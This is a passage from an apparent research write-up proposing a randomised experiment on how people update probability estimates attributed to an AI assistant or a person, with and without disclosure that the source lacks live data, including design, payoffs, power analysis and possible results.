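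### An experiment on the missing case

None of the experiments described so far kept the probability the same while varying both who stated it and whether readers knew that the source had no live data. The closest precedent is *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*. Clinicians estimated the probability that a patient would survive for two weeks, saw advice from an algorithm or another clinician, and revised their estimates, giving more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the other clinician's.

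The same structure would work for facts that are already settled but unknown to the source. Researchers could collect questions about whether particular officials are still in office. They would put these to a language model without search and to people who had read only an 18-month-old briefing. They would keep questions on which both answered about 70%, and choose a set in which 70% of the officials had stayed. The number would then be accurate and the labels true. They would add some questions at 40% and 90%, also accurate, so that participants didn't see the same figure every time. They would use a trial run to find and remove questions that people could answer from memory.

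Each participant would see one of twelve versions, made by combining these elements.

| Element | Versions |
|---|---|
| Source | An AI assistant, or a person |
| Disclosure | None, or "I can't look this up, and my information is 18 months old. My estimate allows for that." |
| Format | "Likely", or "about 70%", or "about 70%, because roughly seven in ten comparable officials have stayed on" |

The reason must not mention the age of the information, because that would reveal the lack of live data in every version. The two shorter formats would need a neutral sentence of the same length, perhaps about what the office does, because longer replies can raise confidence by themselves. Another group would see the disclosure without "My estimate allows for that".

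Participants would give a probability, read the statement and give a new probability. They would then choose whether to send a letter to the official without checking or pay 40p to check first. Sending the letter without checking pays £2 if the official is still there and nothing otherwise, while checking leaves them with a guaranteed £1.60. Checking is the better choice if they think the probability is below 80%. Someone who accepts 70% expects only £1.40 from sending the letter and should check, while someone who reads the statement as 85% expects £1.70 and should send it. Paying participants for one randomly chosen round would keep the cost down. At the end, they would explain in their own words what the 70% referred to and how they thought the source had reached it.

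If about 1,700 people each answered eight such questions, and the correlation were again 0.2, the study would be large enough to detect a difference of 0.15 between the two sources in the effect of disclosure. The main measure should be the final probability, adjusted for the initial one, because the weight on advice is very unstable near 70%. A second session, in which participants learn the outcome after each round, would show whether the effects persist with experience.

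| Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The AI and the person have the same influence, with or without disclosure | Readers respond to the number and make little use of the source |
| The person has more influence, but only without disclosure | Readers assume that a person has seen recent news |
| The AI has more influence, but only without disclosure | Readers assume that the AI has looked the answer up |
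| One source has more influence even with disclosure | Readers prefer it for some other reason, such as its supposed skill |
| Disclosure leaves beliefs unchanged but more people check | Readers take it as a statement about the strength of the evidence |
| "Likely" and "about 70%" give the same average, but "likely" gives a wider spread | The word makes readers disagree more without biasing them as a group |
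| The reason has no more effect than the neutral sentence | Any extra confidence comes from the length of the reply |

A finding of no difference between the sources would be informative with a sample this size, because the 95% interval would extend only about 0.05 standard deviations either way. That is one percentage point if answers have a standard deviation of 20 points.

Disclosure may lower final estimates because readers give the source less weight, or because they discount the 70% again for the 18 months it already covers. Both would lower the estimate of someone who starts at 50%, but they have opposite effects on someone who starts at 80%. With a weight of 0.5, that person would end at 75% without disclosure. If disclosure halves the weight, they end at 77.5%. If they keep the weight but treat the 70% as 50%, they end at 65%. The experiment therefore needs some questions on which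 people start out fairly sure that the official has stayed.
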